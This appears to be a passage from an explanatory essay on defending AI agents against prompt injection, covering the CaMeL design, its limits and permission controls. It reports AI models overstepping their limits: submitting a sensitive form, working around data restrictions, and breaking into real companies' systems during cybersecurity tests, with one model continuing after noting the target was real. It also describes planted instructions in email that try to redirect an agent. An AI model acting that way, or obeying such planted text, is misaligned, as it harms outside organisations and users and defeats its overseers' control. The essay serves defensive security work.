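1. A "privileged" model receives only the manager's request and turns it into a plan: find the accountant's latest message, get the invoice number from it, fetch that invoice, and send it to the accountant's address in the contact list. The model never sees any mail, so nothing in the mail can add a step.
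2. A "quarantined" model reads the accountant's message and returns the invoice number. It has no tools, so it cannot send anything even if the message tells it to.
3. An interpreter, the program that carries out the plan, records where each value came from. The invoice number came from an email, and the address came from the manager's contacts.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against a security policy. For example, the policy might allow a file to go only to people who are already entitled to read it.

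The plan is a Python program, so the order of its steps is fixed before any untrusted text arrives (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026).

Suppose the accountant has forwarded the stranger's message, and the quarantined model reads the planted instruction. It might return "payroll" instead of an invoice number. The interpreter would then search the invoices for "payroll" and find nothing. If the manager had instead asked the assistant to send the file to whoever the accountant named, the stranger could also supply the address. But the interpreter would have recorded that the address came from an email, and the policy would stop the payroll file from going there. This protection depends on a correct interpreter and a sensible policy, which engineers can inspect, and not on how persuasive the text is.

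On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly all injection attacks while completing about as many tasks as before, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes CaMeL as much more secure than tool filtering, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, but with a "comparatively modest utility cost", meaning that it completes fewer of the user's tasks. The paper predicts that this loss will shrink as models become better at planning and writing programs.

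Some failures are hard to avoid, because the privileged model has to plan before anyone has read the mail. If the accountant writes that the invoice is in a shared folder, a plan that searches only the manager's files will fail. Whether such failures are acceptable depends on the office. In a hypothetical example, an assistant handles 10,000 tasks a month, and the restrictions make it fail at 500 more of them. If each takes a person five minutes, that adds about 42 hours of work a month. If the restrictions prevent one leak a month, they are worth having whenever a leak would do more harm than the loss of a week of someone's time, as a leaked payroll file surely would.

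### What the plan and the permissions leave open

CaMeL protects actions better than it protects information. If the manager asks for a summary of a supplier's message, an instruction planted in the message can still make the quarantined model write a false summary. The system sends nothing and breaks no rule, but the manager may believe the summary and pay the wrong amount. The quarantined model could also return the number of a different invoice that the accountant is allowed to see. The policy would then allow the system to send the accountant the wrong invoice.

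Someone has to write the policy. If it allows any file to go to any address in the contact list, an attacker who has taken over a colleague's account can still receive files. A strict policy blocks ordinary work. The manager can be asked to approve every doubtful transfer, but the safeguard then depends partly on her. After approving several hundred harmless requests, she may stop reading them, much as the operator in Tempe stopped watching the road.

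CaMeL also treats the request as trusted. If the manager pastes a stranger's text into the request, the privileged model will read that text when it makes the plan. Requests from another agent raise a similar problem. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to systems of several agents and considers an attacker's instruction that is stored in a database and then passes from one agent to another.

Microsoft has developed a related approach called FIDES. PYMNTS reports that it controls how information can flow through an agent and is meant to block indirect injection by fixed rules instead of a model's judgement.

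### Why an agent may need both

Hardening lowers the probability q that the model follows a planted instruction. Limits on the agent lower the probability h that the resulting action is both permitted and harmful. The probability of harm from one malicious message is therefore

q × h,

where h applies to the messages that succeed in fooling the model. The figures below are invented.

| Defence | q | h | Harmful actions per 10,000 malicious messages |
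|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 100% | 2,000 |
| Hardened model | 1% | 100% | 100 |
| Limited permissions | 20% | 5% | 100 |
| Both, if h is unchanged | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| Both, if h rises to 40% | 1% | 40% | 40 |

The last row covers the plausible case in which the planted instructions that still fool a hardened model are the ones that look most like ordinary requests, which the permissions allow. Even then, using both defences leaves less than half the harm that either leaves alone. Limits also cap the damage from each successful attack, because an assistant that can reach only the invoices folder cannot leak the payroll file.

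According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's guidance of March 2026 also advises designing systems so that a successful manipulation has limited effects. The guidance compares the most effective real attacks to social engineering, in which someone tricks a person into helping. Limiting the effects is sensible for the invoice task, where the right actions are easy to specify in advance.

On other tasks, agents are much harder to restrict. A company might ask a coding agent to fix the fault described in a customer's bug report. It has to take direction from a stranger's text, so nobody can write the full plan before reading that text. The agent needs permission to edit the code, which would also let it add a security hole. Much of the safety therefore depends on the model distinguishing legitimate requests from malicious ones, with little to fall back on if it fails.

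This is a good reason to keep hardening models, but limits still help even here. The agent can work on a copy of the code, without passwords or customer data, and a programmer can review its changes before anyone uses them. Review takes time and misses some faults, so the company loses part of what it hoped to gain from the agent. If it cannot spare the time for review and a bad change could do serious harm, an attack success rate of 0.5 per cent per attempt is too high for the job, though much better than 7 per cent.

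Permissions can also help when there is no attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact. Training a model to ignore planted instructions would not necessarily prevent such actions, but requiring a person to approve sensitive forms before they were submitted could have prevented the first kind.

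### Security exercises that reached real companies

An agent can do its task competently and still cause harm if it has access to systems it should not reach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In 6 of the 141,006 runs reviewed, models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Four of those runs hit a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and the model there reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Breaking in was the assigned task, and the models did it with basic techniques, so a more skilful model would not have been safer. A closed connection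 would have prevented all three incidents, which supports Anthropic's view that they were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. The models' judgement still mattered. In all four runs against that company, Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but that did not make it stop. In another incident, an internal research model did stop when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in.
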